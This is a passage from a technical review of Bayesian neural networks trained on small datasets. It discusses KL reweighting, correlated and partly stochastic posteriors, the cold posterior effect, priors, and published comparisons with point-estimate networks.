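The simplest remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number below one or, equivalently, the log-likelihood by a number above one. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Huix, Durmus and colleagues studied two-layer networks with a growing number of neurons. They found that the two terms balance only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to neurons.

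Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, recommend multiplying the log-likelihood in the ELBO by the number of weights divided by the number of examples. They tested this by adapting a pre-trained ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images. All the weights had the same spread, and the algorithm learned the settings of the prior along with the means. Accuracy was 28.6% with the ordinary ELBO and 87.3% with the reweighted one. During training with the ordinary ELBO, the KL term shrank towards zero while the fit hardly improved.

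For the 60 digits, the recommended factor would be about 47,000. It would raise the limit on the KL divergence from 138 nats in total to 2.3 nats per weight, regardless of the number of examples. But training would then treat the 60 digits as 2.8 million, so the spreads would no longer measure how much uncertainty 60 digits leave. In a regression test, the reweighted objective matched the exact posterior well near the data but underestimated the variance far from it. The method also chose its settings without a validation set and in far less time than a grid search. Both are advantages on a small dataset, even if the spreads are a poor measure of uncertainty.

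### Posteriors with correlated weights

A second remedy is to let the weights be correlated. A full covariance matrix for 2.8 million weights would have almost four trillion distinct entries, so practical methods use a simpler structure. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) puts the correlations into the dropout noise, which has one value per unit instead of one per weight. The method passes the noise through a series of reflections, each needing only one extra vector per layer. Nguyen and colleagues note that some earlier structured posteriors took a lot of computation and were hard to use in convolutional networks.

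Modelling some of the correlations between weights does not always fix the underfitting. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, fitted Bayesian linear regression with 1,024 features to 20 data points, learning the strength of the signal and the noise from the ELBO. An independent posterior attributed too much of the data to noise and underfitted. A low-rank covariance with an independent variance added for each weight did the same, even at rank 512. A low-rank covariance without those variances overfitted. The errors disappeared only as the rank approached 1,024.

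This is worse than the linear results above, where the prior and noise level were fixed and the mean was always right. When the algorithm learns the prior and noise level from the ELBO, a poor covariance makes the predictions themselves inaccurate. Harvey and colleagues could correct the underfitting at a modest rank by reweighting the objective, but that brings back a setting to tune. They expect all these errors to shrink with more data.

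*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the redundancy that Kurle and colleagues identified. Moving the current weights in some directions leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, to a first approximation. VIKING learns one variance for all of those directions and another for the rest. With 60 examples, at most 60 directions affect the loss. Making the posterior ten times narrower than the prior in these directions adds about 108 nats to the KL divergence from the prior, which is within the limit of 138, and keeping the prior's spread in the other directions adds nothing. A mean-field posterior would have to narrow all 2.8 million weights, which would add about 5 million nats.

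The method's drawback is the computation it needs. The important directions change as the weights change, so the algorithm has to repeatedly split random noise into its two parts by solving a system with one equation per example. This system is small with only 60 examples, so the method needs less computation than it would on a large dataset. Fadel and colleagues report better results than a wide range of other methods, although two variances describe uncertainty only crudely. They also noticed that IVON learned almost the same variance for every weight on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its separate variances add little information.

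Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, change the network instead. They write each weight matrix as a product $W = AB^\top$ of two narrow matrices and give the entries of $A$ and $B$ independent distributions. Entries of $W$ that share a factor are correlated. At rank 15, a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix needs only 30,000 random numbers. The whole digit network would need about 97,000, which raises the limit per number to 0.0014 nats, 29 times higher than before but still very low. Toure and Stephens also include an adjustable factor on the KL term.

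The method requires choosing a rank, and if the rank is too low, the network can't represent the right function. In tests, the method predicted about as well as an ensemble of five ordinary networks while using up to 33 times fewer parameters, though the ensemble sometimes had a better negative log-likelihood on data similar to the training data.

### Making only some of the weights random

A partly stochastic network has distributions over some of its weights and point estimates for the rest. Kurle and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Dusenberry and colleagues that finds the main weight matrices by MAP estimation and multiplies them by random factors, one for each input and each output of a layer. The digit network would have about 6,800 random factors, so the limit would be 0.02 nats per factor, about 400 times the limit per weight with 2.8 million random weights. Kurle and colleagues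 argue that the method avoids the problem of redundant directions, because MAP estimation only has to find one of many equivalent settings and the random factors do not have the same redundancy.

However, the KL term no longer applies to the main weights, so they can overfit like any point estimate and need a well-chosen penalty.

Making only the output layer random is simpler still. In a regression network with 1,000 units in its last hidden layer, the random part is a linear model with 1,000 weights, and a computer can calculate its exact posterior for a given noise level without assuming the weights are independent. But the hidden layers still learn a fixed set of features from the same few examples. The posterior leaves out uncertainty about those features, and averaging over that uncertainty is how a distribution over weights can improve most on a well-tuned penalty.

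## Whether the exact posterior would help: priors, likelihoods and sharpening

A better approximation to the posterior helps only if the exact posterior predicts well, and Bayes' rule guarantees that only when the prior and the likelihood are right. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, but several groups have sampled from it using far more computation than ordinary training needs. Their results seemed to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement came from data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The prior also matters, most of all when there are few examples.

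### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested posteriors with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left[P(D \mid w)\,p(w)\right]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. A temperature below one gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated on the most probable weights, and as $T$ approaches zero only the MAP weights remain. Sharpening is equivalent to counting every example $1/T$ times. In the earlier case with two equally likely settings, the data favoured A over B by 3 to 1. The odds become 9 to 1 at $T = 0.5$ and 59,000 to 1 at $T = 0.1$.

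Some methods sharpen only the likelihood, which has the same effect as multiplying the KL term in the ELBO by $T$. With a Gaussian prior, this differs from sharpening the whole posterior only in the variance of the prior.

Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and a text network trained to classify IMDB film reviews. Their sampler resembles gradient descent with momentum, but adds random noise at each step so that the weights it visits follow the posterior. For the ResNet, they ran the sampler for 1,500 epochs and averaged the predictions of 27 saved networks. The baseline, a single network trained for 200 epochs, had an accuracy of 92.22%.

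At $T = 1$, the average of 27 networks did worse than the single network. Accuracy and NLL both improved clearly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and at $T = 0.0001$ the average did better than the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. That comparison was slightly unfair to the Bayesian network, because Wenzel and colleagues reported the baseline at the epoch with the best test score.

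Earlier papers had used cold posteriors too, two of them because of errors in their code. Papers on variational inference had multiplied the KL term by factors between 0.5 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

They then looked for a fault in the sampler. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, it agreed closely with HMC, and $T = 1$ was best, as theory requires. Changing the minibatch size on the real datasets did not remove the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because random ResNets drawn from it each typically put most of their probability on the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect on CIFAR-10 either.

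### Results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks of similar size. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose low points are the probable settings. It simulates a long path, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Every step uses the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, one sample took about 70,000 steps, and the full run of three chains took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

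The table gives each method's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and on a version of it with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise. "Agreement" is the share of uncorrupted test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. For HMC, agreement is measured between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
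| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |

At $T = 1$, which means no sharpening, HMC was six percentage points more accurate than the single network. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting weights, achieved most of that gain. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures Izmailov and colleagues tried.

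These networks were trained without data augmentation, which can't easily be combined with HMC. Wenzel and colleagues' single network reached 92.2% with augmentation, although it had a slightly different design and was trained on 50,000 images instead of 40,960. On this dataset, adding augmentation to a point estimate probably helps more than replacing it with near-exact averaging.

The more relevant test for small datasets covered five regression problems, including Yacht and Boston Housing, which have a few hundred examples each. Izmailov and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and 20 random splits of each dataset. HMC matched or beat the other methods on nearly every measure, often by a wide margin. The exception was Boston Housing, where two methods that approximate the posterior from the weights visited during ordinary training had slightly lower squared error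 but a much worse likelihood. These results are some of the best evidence that an accurate posterior can improve predictions from small samples.

On corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single network and much worse than an ensemble, although lowering the temperature helped considerably. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by Izmailov and colleagues that traced the problem to standard priors.

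The prior can make a Bayesian network unreliable on images that differ from its training data. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. Its weights never affect the likelihood, so they keep their prior distribution in the exact posterior, whereas an L2 penalty sets them to zero. If noise lights up that pixel in a new image, each sampled network adds a random amount to its hidden units, but the L2-penalised network ignores the pixel. Small training sets leave more combinations of pixels untested in this way, so a Bayesian network trained on a few scans from one hospital may be especially unreliable on scans from another machine.

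### Augmentation and curated labels

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and the benefit of sharpening disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues explain why sharpening helps when augmentation is used. The sampler uses one random version of each image at each step, so in the long run it averages the log-likelihood over all the versions. Each version then counts as only a fraction of an example, which softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit. Lowering the temperature partly reverses this softening.

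Augmentation can't explain why sharpening helped on the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the text. The prior is one possible cause. Wenzel and colleagues gave each weight a prior variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues used 1/40 and found no benefit from sharpening.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blamed the way people build benchmark datasets. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and the curators keep it only if everyone agrees. The probability that all of them choose label $y$ is

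$$P(y \mid x, w)^S$$

which is the ordinary likelihood sharpened to a temperature of $1/S$. With three labellers, an image that each would call a cat with probability 0.9 gets a unanimous "cat" 73% of the time, but at probability 0.6 the figure is only 22%. An image in the dataset is therefore probably an easy one, and a model that ignores this treats the label as weaker evidence than it is.

Aitchison tested the idea on photographs of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He made one dataset from randomly chosen galaxies and a curated one from the galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most, with 2,500 training images in each. Sharpening changed the error by a factor of about three on the curated set, but by only about 20% on the random set. He used augmentation on both sets, which may explain why sharpening helped at all on the random set, but not why it helped so much more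 on the curated set.

In a second test, he trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with either the usual single label or about 50 labels per image from different people. Sharpening helped a lot with one label but barely helped with 50. Adding random errors to the labels also removed the benefit, and with enough errors sharpening became harmful.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found evidence that curation is not the usual cause. The full CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) datasets are both curated, yet without augmentation $T = 1$ was close to the best temperature on each. They also simulated curation, using a trained network in place of the labellers. Sharpening helped only when they curated the test images as well as the training images, so this benefit probably won't appear when a model is trained on clear-cut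 cases but must predict ambiguous ones.

### A likelihood that assumes noisy labels

In regression, the modeller sets the noise level, but the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues worked out how much label noise it implies. Suppose that before seeing the label of a training image, every combination of probabilities for its $C$ classes is equally plausible. After one label, the average probability of that class is $2/(C+1)$. Sharpening the likelihood counts the label $1/T$ times and raises the average to

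$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

| Temperature | Confidence with 10 classes | Confidence with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 50.5% |

These are confidences in a label the model has already seen. A 2% confidence makes little sense for CIFAR-100, whose labels are nearly all correct. A real network's prior does not make all class probabilities equally plausible, so its confidence may be higher or lower. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the standard likelihood with one that has an explicit setting for label noise. At $T = 1$, this likelihood matched or outperformed sharpening, even with augmentation.

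Overestimating the noise distorts the estimate most when there are few examples. In the one-weight regression example, suppose the prior variance is 1 and the true noise variance is 0.1, but the model's noise variance is set to 1. With two examples, the estimated weight is 67% of the average answer when it should be 95%. With 100 examples, it is 99% when it should be 99.9%. Sharpening only the likelihood, with $T = 0.1$, corrects the posterior exactly.

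*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a more general account. It proves that a wrong prior or likelihood makes sharpening helpful only if the resulting posterior underfits. It also shows that a sharpened posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, with another likelihood and another prior. Splitting the sharpened likelihood into two factors shows how this can work:

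$$P(y \mid x, w)^{1/T} = \frac{P(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid x, w)^{1/T}} \times \sum_{k} P(k \mid x, w)^{1/T}$$

The first factor is a proper likelihood, since it sums to one over the classes. The second does not depend on the label, so it can become part of the prior. This second factor equals 1 if the network is certain about the image and is smaller if it is unsure, so the new prior favours weights that make confident predictions on the training images. In Aitchison's model, the second factor is the probability that the labellers agree.

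Sharpening therefore departs less from Bayesian reasoning than it first appears to. But the new likelihood also implies sharper predictions for new images, while practitioners usually keep the network's original output. The theory does not determine the temperature, so the user has to tune it, which requires data.

### The prior and the size of the training set

A fixed prior has more influence on the posterior when the dataset is small, so a bad prior should do more harm as $n$ falls. Noci and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-20 on random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation. Sharpening gave no benefit with all of the roughly 73,000 images. It helped on the subsets, which had between 4,096 and 32,768 images, and helped most on the smallest. They used the same number of training steps for every subset, and repeating the experiment with fewer steps on the smaller subsets gave almost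 identical results.

Noci and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the prior is at fault. The SVHN result alone does not establish that, because the spread of the posterior always matters more when data are scarce, whether sharpening helps or hurts. In the one-weight example with the right prior and likelihood, sharpening all the way to the MAP weight raises the expected loss from 0.144 to 0.167 nats with two examples, but only from 0.00493 to 0.00495 with 100. A likelihood that exaggerates label noise could also have produced the SVHN pattern.

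Sharpening the posterior can help even when the likelihood is correct. Noci and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to separate points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clusters in the plane. The log-odds of the two classes are an exactly linear function of the coordinates, so the best possible boundary is a straight line and the standard likelihood is correct. They did not augment or curate the data. Sharpening still improved the results, and it helped more when there were fewer points. With 32 points, the boundary was more complicated at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0.01$. The Gaussian prior on the weights appears to give too much probability to complicated functions, and 32 examples are too few to rule them out.

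With scarce data, averaging over the exact posterior can work much better than a point estimate or can do worse, depending on how well the prior suits the network and the task. Wenzel and colleagues compared the posterior at $T = 1$ with the MAP weights from the same prior on shrinking training sets. On CIFAR-10, the NLL of the MAP network became much worse as the training set shrank, while that of the posterior average rose only gradually. On the film reviews, the accuracy and NLL of the posterior average worsened quickly, and by more than those of the point estimate.

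*Priors Matter* (2025) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and so starts with almost no data. Across 50 runs on each of four simple video games, colder posteriors were associated with higher scores.

### Which priors fit trained networks

To find better priors, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained without any penalty (*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*). In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with many values near zero and a few large ones. A Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to be similar.

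They then used these patterns as priors and sampled from the resulting posteriors. In fully connected networks on two image datasets, heavy-tailed priors gave lower error and NLL than a Gaussian prior at $T = 1$, and sharpening no longer helped. This supports the view that the Gaussian prior was the problem in these networks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that on Fashion-MNIST, one of the two datasets, sharpening had improved accuracy by only about 0.25 percentage points.

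In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors reduced the benefit of sharpening but mostly predicted worse than a Gaussian. Priors with correlated neighbouring weights predicted better, but on CIFAR-10 they increased the benefit of sharpening. On small regression datasets, heavy tails brought little or no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues also found only small differences between priors when they used HMC on the film reviews. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic.

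Nearly all of these tests used tens of thousands of examples, so they are weak evidence about the prior's importance with 100 examples, when it has far more influence. Fortuin and colleagues' method also needs a well-trained network to copy. Someone with 100 examples would need one trained on another dataset, as with priors taken from pre-trained networks.

### Priors for small samples

The horseshoe prior is a heavy-tailed prior that statisticians designed for problems in which most weights should be near zero. It gives every weight its own scale:

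$$w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2\lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0, 1)$$

The shared scale $\tau$ pulls all the weights towards zero, while the very heavy tail of the half-Cauchy distribution allows individual weights to stay large. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the data consist of one measurement of each weight, with noise variance 1. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior mean of each weight is half its measurement, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 5 becomes 2.5. The horseshoe prior shrinks the small value more, to 0.17, and the large one much less, to 4.6.

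Ghosh and Doshi-Velez applied horseshoe priors to neural networks in 2017 to let the data determine how many hidden units a network needs. Fortuin and colleagues note that this work approximated the posterior with independent Gaussians, which limits the prior's influence.

A spike-and-slab prior gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) argues for heavy-tailed priors instead, because standard samplers and mean-field approximations can both handle them. It proves that a deliberately oversized network with a heavy-tailed prior adapts to the smoothness of the true function and to the number of input dimensions that matter, without the user specifying either. The proof is about convergence rates as the sample grows, so it doesn't quantify the benefit with 100 examples.

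Tran and colleagues start from functions instead of weights in *All You Need Is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022). The user first chooses a Gaussian process, whose settings describe how large and how smooth the function is likely to be. Without using any labels, an algorithm then adjusts the prior on the weights until networks drawn from it produce similar functions. This suits small samples because a doctor may know roughly how quickly risk changes with age but has no way to judge what a weight in the second layer should be. If the chosen smoothness is wrong, though, a few examples will not correct it.

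The scale of the prior may matter more than its shape. As described earlier, Coulson and Wells proved that averaging under a network prior of fixed scale can estimate large Gaussian means worse than the raw measurements do, and that giving the scale its own heavy-tailed prior avoids this. The reason lies in how fast the probability of large measurements falls. Let $r$ be the distance of the $p$ measurements from zero, and suppose that averaging moves them a distance $s(r)$ towards zero. The expected squared error is then $p$ plus the average of

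$$s(r)^2 - 2\left[s'(r) + \frac{p-1}{r}\,s(r)\right]$$

With a fixed scale and $d$ layers, the probability density of the measurements falls roughly like $e^{-\kappa r^{2/d}}$ for some constant $\kappa$, so $s(r)$ is proportional to $r^{2/d-1}$. Far from zero, the squared term is then larger, and the error exceeds $p$. If the density falls only like $r^{-c}$, the shift is $c/r$ and the whole expression equals $c\,[c - 2(p-2)]/r^2$, which is negative when $c$ is below $2(p-2)$. Such a density has a finite integral only if $c$ is greater than $p$. Both conditions can hold only with five or more means, and five is also the smallest number covered by the guarantee of Coulson and Wells.

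Deeper networks have heavier tails, but at any fixed depth the tails are still too light. The result is about estimating unknowns from one noisy measurement each, which is about as scarce as data can be, but it does not involve learning a function from inputs to outputs. It suggests learning the scale of a network's output from the data instead of fixing it in advance, as the evidence framework does for the strength of an L2 penalty.

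### Cheaper ways to sample

The Langevin sampler in the HMC comparison ran for 10,000 epochs, used about 6,000 times less computation than HMC, and was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate. The version with momentum and a cyclical step size matched HMC's accuracy. Neither reproduced HMC's predictions exactly, and both were more accurate on corrupted images. A sampler that uses little computation can therefore predict well without closely approximating the posterior.

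HMC takes less computation on small datasets because each step passes through all the examples. With the same network, a step on 500 examples needs about 1/80 of the computation of a step on 40,960. For the small regression problems, Izmailov and colleagues ran a single chain of 100 iterations. Computation is therefore less of an obstacle to getting a good posterior when data is scarce, which is also when averaging should help most.

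Particle methods train several networks together and push them apart so that they don't all settle on the same solution. Some push apart the weights, while others push apart the predictions because networks with different weights can compute the same function. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares four particle methods with Bayes by Backprop, IVON and the Laplace approximation on three image datasets without augmentation, using four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001.

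The choice of method mattered much more than the shape of the prior. Bayes by Backprop and IVON benefited greatly from sharpening but generally had the weakest results even at their best temperatures. The particle methods were less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training. These runs used no augmentation, so sharpening probably helps mean-field networks in large part by offsetting the approximation's excess uncertainty near the training data.

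Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then trying different shapes of prior. That order is sensible for datasets as large as theirs. But they kept the scale of each prior fixed and did not test priors on functions, and those are the choices that matter most with few examples.

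## Comparisons for networks trained from scratch

In theory, averaging over weights can either help or hurt when examples are few, so only experiments can determine how often it helps. A fair comparison gives averaging and the point estimate the same examples, equal tuning effort and enough training to converge. Most published comparisons don't meet all three conditions, and this usually puts the point estimate at a disadvantage.

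### Sampled posteriors on small datasets

The earliest results are among the most favourable. In the mid-1990s, Rasmussen sampled network weights with Monte Carlo methods in *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning*. These networks outperformed other leading methods of the time on five real tasks with limited data, and the sampling took only modest computer time.

Rasmussen's 1996 thesis, *Evaluation of Gaussian Processes and Other Methods for Non-Linear Regression*, compared neural networks whose weights were sampled from the posterior with networks trained using early stopping, which halts training when the error on held-out examples begins to rise. The sampled networks predicted better, even with fairly short sampling runs. Early stopping was the usual protection against overfitting at the time, but it is a weak baseline on small datasets because the held-out examples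 can't be used for fitting. A Bayesian neural network can be fitted to every example, as can a network with an L2 penalty set by MacKay's evidence framework.

In 2003, the organisers of a feature-selection challenge released five two-class problems with between 500 and 100,000 inputs, many of which were deliberately useless. The smallest training set had 100 examples with 10,000 inputs each. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won. They first reduced the number of inputs, then sampled networks from the posterior under a prior with a separate scale for each input. On some problems they combined the results with those of another Bayesian model.

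We can't tell from their win which of these steps mattered. To investigate, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman gave the same reduced inputs to other methods in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They ranked five methods by test error on each problem, with 1 the best, and averaged the ranks.

| Method | Inputs chosen by simple tests | Inputs chosen by a Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | 1.5 | 1.6 |
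| Random forests | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Boosted trees | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Bagged neural networks | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Boosted neural networks | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Bagging, which trains several networks on random resamples of the data and averages them, did much worse than the Bayesian networks, so averaging alone does not fully explain their win. The prior, the sampler or Neal and Zhang's skill in setting up the models must have contributed. Boosting, which trains networks in sequence so that each corrects earlier ones' errors, came fairly close when a Bayesian network had chosen the inputs. With inputs chosen by simple tests, the Bayesian networks took more than six hours on average and the random forests about two minutes. The comparison omitted single networks with a well-tuned penalty.

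### Gene splicing

Srivastava and colleagues compared dropout with a Bayesian network to find out how much accuracy dropout loses. They chose a genetics problem on which Bayesian networks already did well. Cells can assemble the same gene's RNA in different ways, a process called alternative splicing. The task is to predict the probabilities of three splicing events from 1,014 RNA features. The training set has 2,932 examples and the test set has 733. The score, code quality, measures in bits how close the predicted probabilities are to the targets, and higher is better.

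| Method | Code quality (bits) |
|---|---|
| Network with early stopping | 440 |
| Regression on principal components | 463 |
| Support vector machine on principal components | 487 |
| Network with dropout | 567 |
| Bayesian neural network | 623 |

Dropout closed about 70% of the gap between early stopping and the Bayesian network. The remaining 56 bits are evidence for the Bayesian network, but not specifically for averaging, because the networks also differed in size, prior, training method and who tuned them. The Bayesian network had a few tens of hidden units, while the dropout networks had thousands. Srivastava and colleagues trained only the dropout network and took the other scores from a 2011 paper by Xiong and colleagues. A dropout network with 30 units, or a small network with a tuned L1 penalty, would have helped to separate these causes.

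Comparisons between Bayesian and deep networks on splicing also depend on the dataset and the quantity being predicted. A later analysis had to separate both effects from that of the model before comparing the two approaches. A new prediction target significantly improved accuracy, so on this problem the definition of the task can matter as much as the treatment of the weights.

### Bayes by Backprop on 50,000 digits

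The best-known comparison of variational inference with dropout used far more data. Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units on 50,000 MNIST digits and used another 10,000 to choose the settings. They did not use convolutions or altered copies of the images. These are the error rates on 10,000 test digits:

| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
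|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

At 1,200 units, the mixture prior made 132 errors on 10,000 test images (1.32%) and dropout made 136 (1.36%). That difference is far too small to separate the two methods, and Blundell and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, "perhaps slightly better". A Bayes by Backprop network of the same size had an error of 1.24% when they took it from the end of training instead of from a point with low validation loss, and the lowest test error they saw was 1.12%. The choice of stopping point therefore changed the error more than the choice of method did.

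The difference between the two priors is much larger. With a Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop made 204 errors, 72 more than with the mixture and slightly more than with no regularisation. Learning a distribution over the weights therefore did not help by itself. Errors with the Gaussian prior also rose from 182 to 204 as the network widened. The theory of mean-field posteriors would predict this, although part of the increase could be chance.

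Blundell and colleagues did not tune the methods equally. They tried three learning rates for every method. For Bayes by Backprop, they also considered four choices for the number of weight samples per step and 27 settings of the mixture prior, for up to 324 combinations. They list no alternatives for the dropout rate and no range for the variance of the Gaussian prior. Some of the mixture's advantage over the Gaussian may come from the wider search. Blundell and colleagues also did not train a network with an L1 or L2 penalty, although the mixture prior acts much like an L1 penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a tuned penalty on a point estimate would also have reached 1.3%.

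Bayes by Backprop did give a good way to shrink the trained network. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights by the size of each one's mean divided by its spread, and set the lowest-ranked to zero. Removing 95% of the 2.4 million weights raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%, and removing 98% raised it to 1.39%. Williams showed that L1 penalties also prune networks, so a comparison with them would have been useful here too.

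Only one of Blundell and colleagues' experiments with real data started without any examples. An agent saw descriptions of mushrooms one at a time and chose whether to eat each one. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points, and eating a poisonous one earned either 5 or −35 with equal probability. The agent learned the outcome only if it ate the mushroom. The Bayesian agent drew weights from its current distribution twice, averaged the two predicted rewards for each action and took the action with the higher average. Blundell and colleagues compared it with ordinary networks that took a random action 0%, 1% or 5% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the highest predicted reward.

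Over five runs, the Bayesian agent tried both eating and leaving mushrooms from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. The agent that never acted at random ate none of the first 1,000 or so mushrooms. The Bayesian agent needed fewer examples because it chose which ones to collect. The same benefit might be available to someone who can choose which scans an expert labels next, but not to someone with a fixed set of 100 labelled scans.

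### Small regression datasets

Since about 2015, papers on approximate Bayesian methods have commonly used a set of small regression problems from the UCI repository, including Yacht and Boston Housing. Researchers usually train a small network on 90% of the data and average the results over 20 random splits. HMC has performed well on these problems, as described earlier.

MC dropout became the standard baseline, and many papers reported better results with newer methods. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair because the newer methods were trained to convergence, while the MC dropout networks were trained for a fixed number of iterations. When they trained MC dropout under the same conditions as the newer methods, it improved significantly and matched or outperformed methods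 that had been reported as better.

These results undermine years of claimed improvements in approximate posteriors. They are weaker evidence about whether averaging beats a point estimate, because MC dropout also averages. Trippe and Turner's comparison, described earlier, is more useful for that question. On these problems, noise of a fixed, tuned size did about as well as learning a separate spread for every weight.

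Another source of unfairness affects the NLL in regression. A point estimate needs a value for the noise variance, and a network that has overfitted will underestimate it if it uses its own training errors. Let $v$ be the mean squared error on new data and $s^2$ the variance the model assumes. Compared with setting $s^2 = v$, the extra NLL per example is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v}{s^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{v}{s^2}\right]$$

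If the assumed variance is a quarter of the true squared error, the NLL is 0.81 nats worse than with the correct variance. At a fifth, it is 1.20 nats worse. In Trippe and Turner's results, the MAP network was 1.29 nats worse than the mean-field network on Concrete. An assumed variance a little under a fifth of the right value would produce a gap of that size, even if both networks made equally accurate predictions. Tuning the variance on held-out data would correct this error. A paper that reports a large improvement in NLL should therefore also report the squared error and retune the point estimate's noise variance.

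### Hundreds of digits instead of thousands

The largest reported gains in accuracy on a small image dataset come from Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They compared a Bayesian version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with an ordinary version trained by gradient descent. They trained both on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST images, with equal numbers of each digit. The Bayesian version used a mean-field posterior and a tuned mixture prior of the kind Blundell and colleagues proposed.

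Trained on 500 digits, the Bayesian network was 92.6% accurate and the ordinary network 84.2%. With 1,000 digits, they were 95.2% and 88.3% accurate, and with 5,000, 97.9% and 97.0%. Interpolating between the ordinary network's results at 1,000 and 5,000 digits suggests that it would need 1,700 to 3,000 to match the Bayesian network's accuracy with 500, a three- to sixfold difference in data efficiency.

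However, the ordinary network was a weak baseline. Raina and Schmah describe its training as approximate maximum likelihood and mention no penalty or dropout, so the comparison is between a network with a tuned prior and one with none. Dropout at the usual rates might not have helped much, since Srivastava and colleagues found no benefit from it when they trained a much larger network on 500 digits. But an L1 or L2 penalty tuned as carefully as the mixture prior could have closed much of the gap, and so could predicting with only the means of the Bayesian network's weights. Without these two controls, we can't tell how much of the eight-point gap came from averaging over weights.

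The result does show that a mean-field posterior need not underfit badly on a few hundred examples. The network's small size probably helps explain this. LeNet-5 has roughly 60,000 weights. If networks drawn from a Gaussian prior guess evenly among the ten digits, 500 examples would limit the KL divergence to about 1,150 nats, or 0.02 nats per weight. That is nearly 400 times the limit per weight in the earlier example, which had 60 examples and 2.8 million weights.

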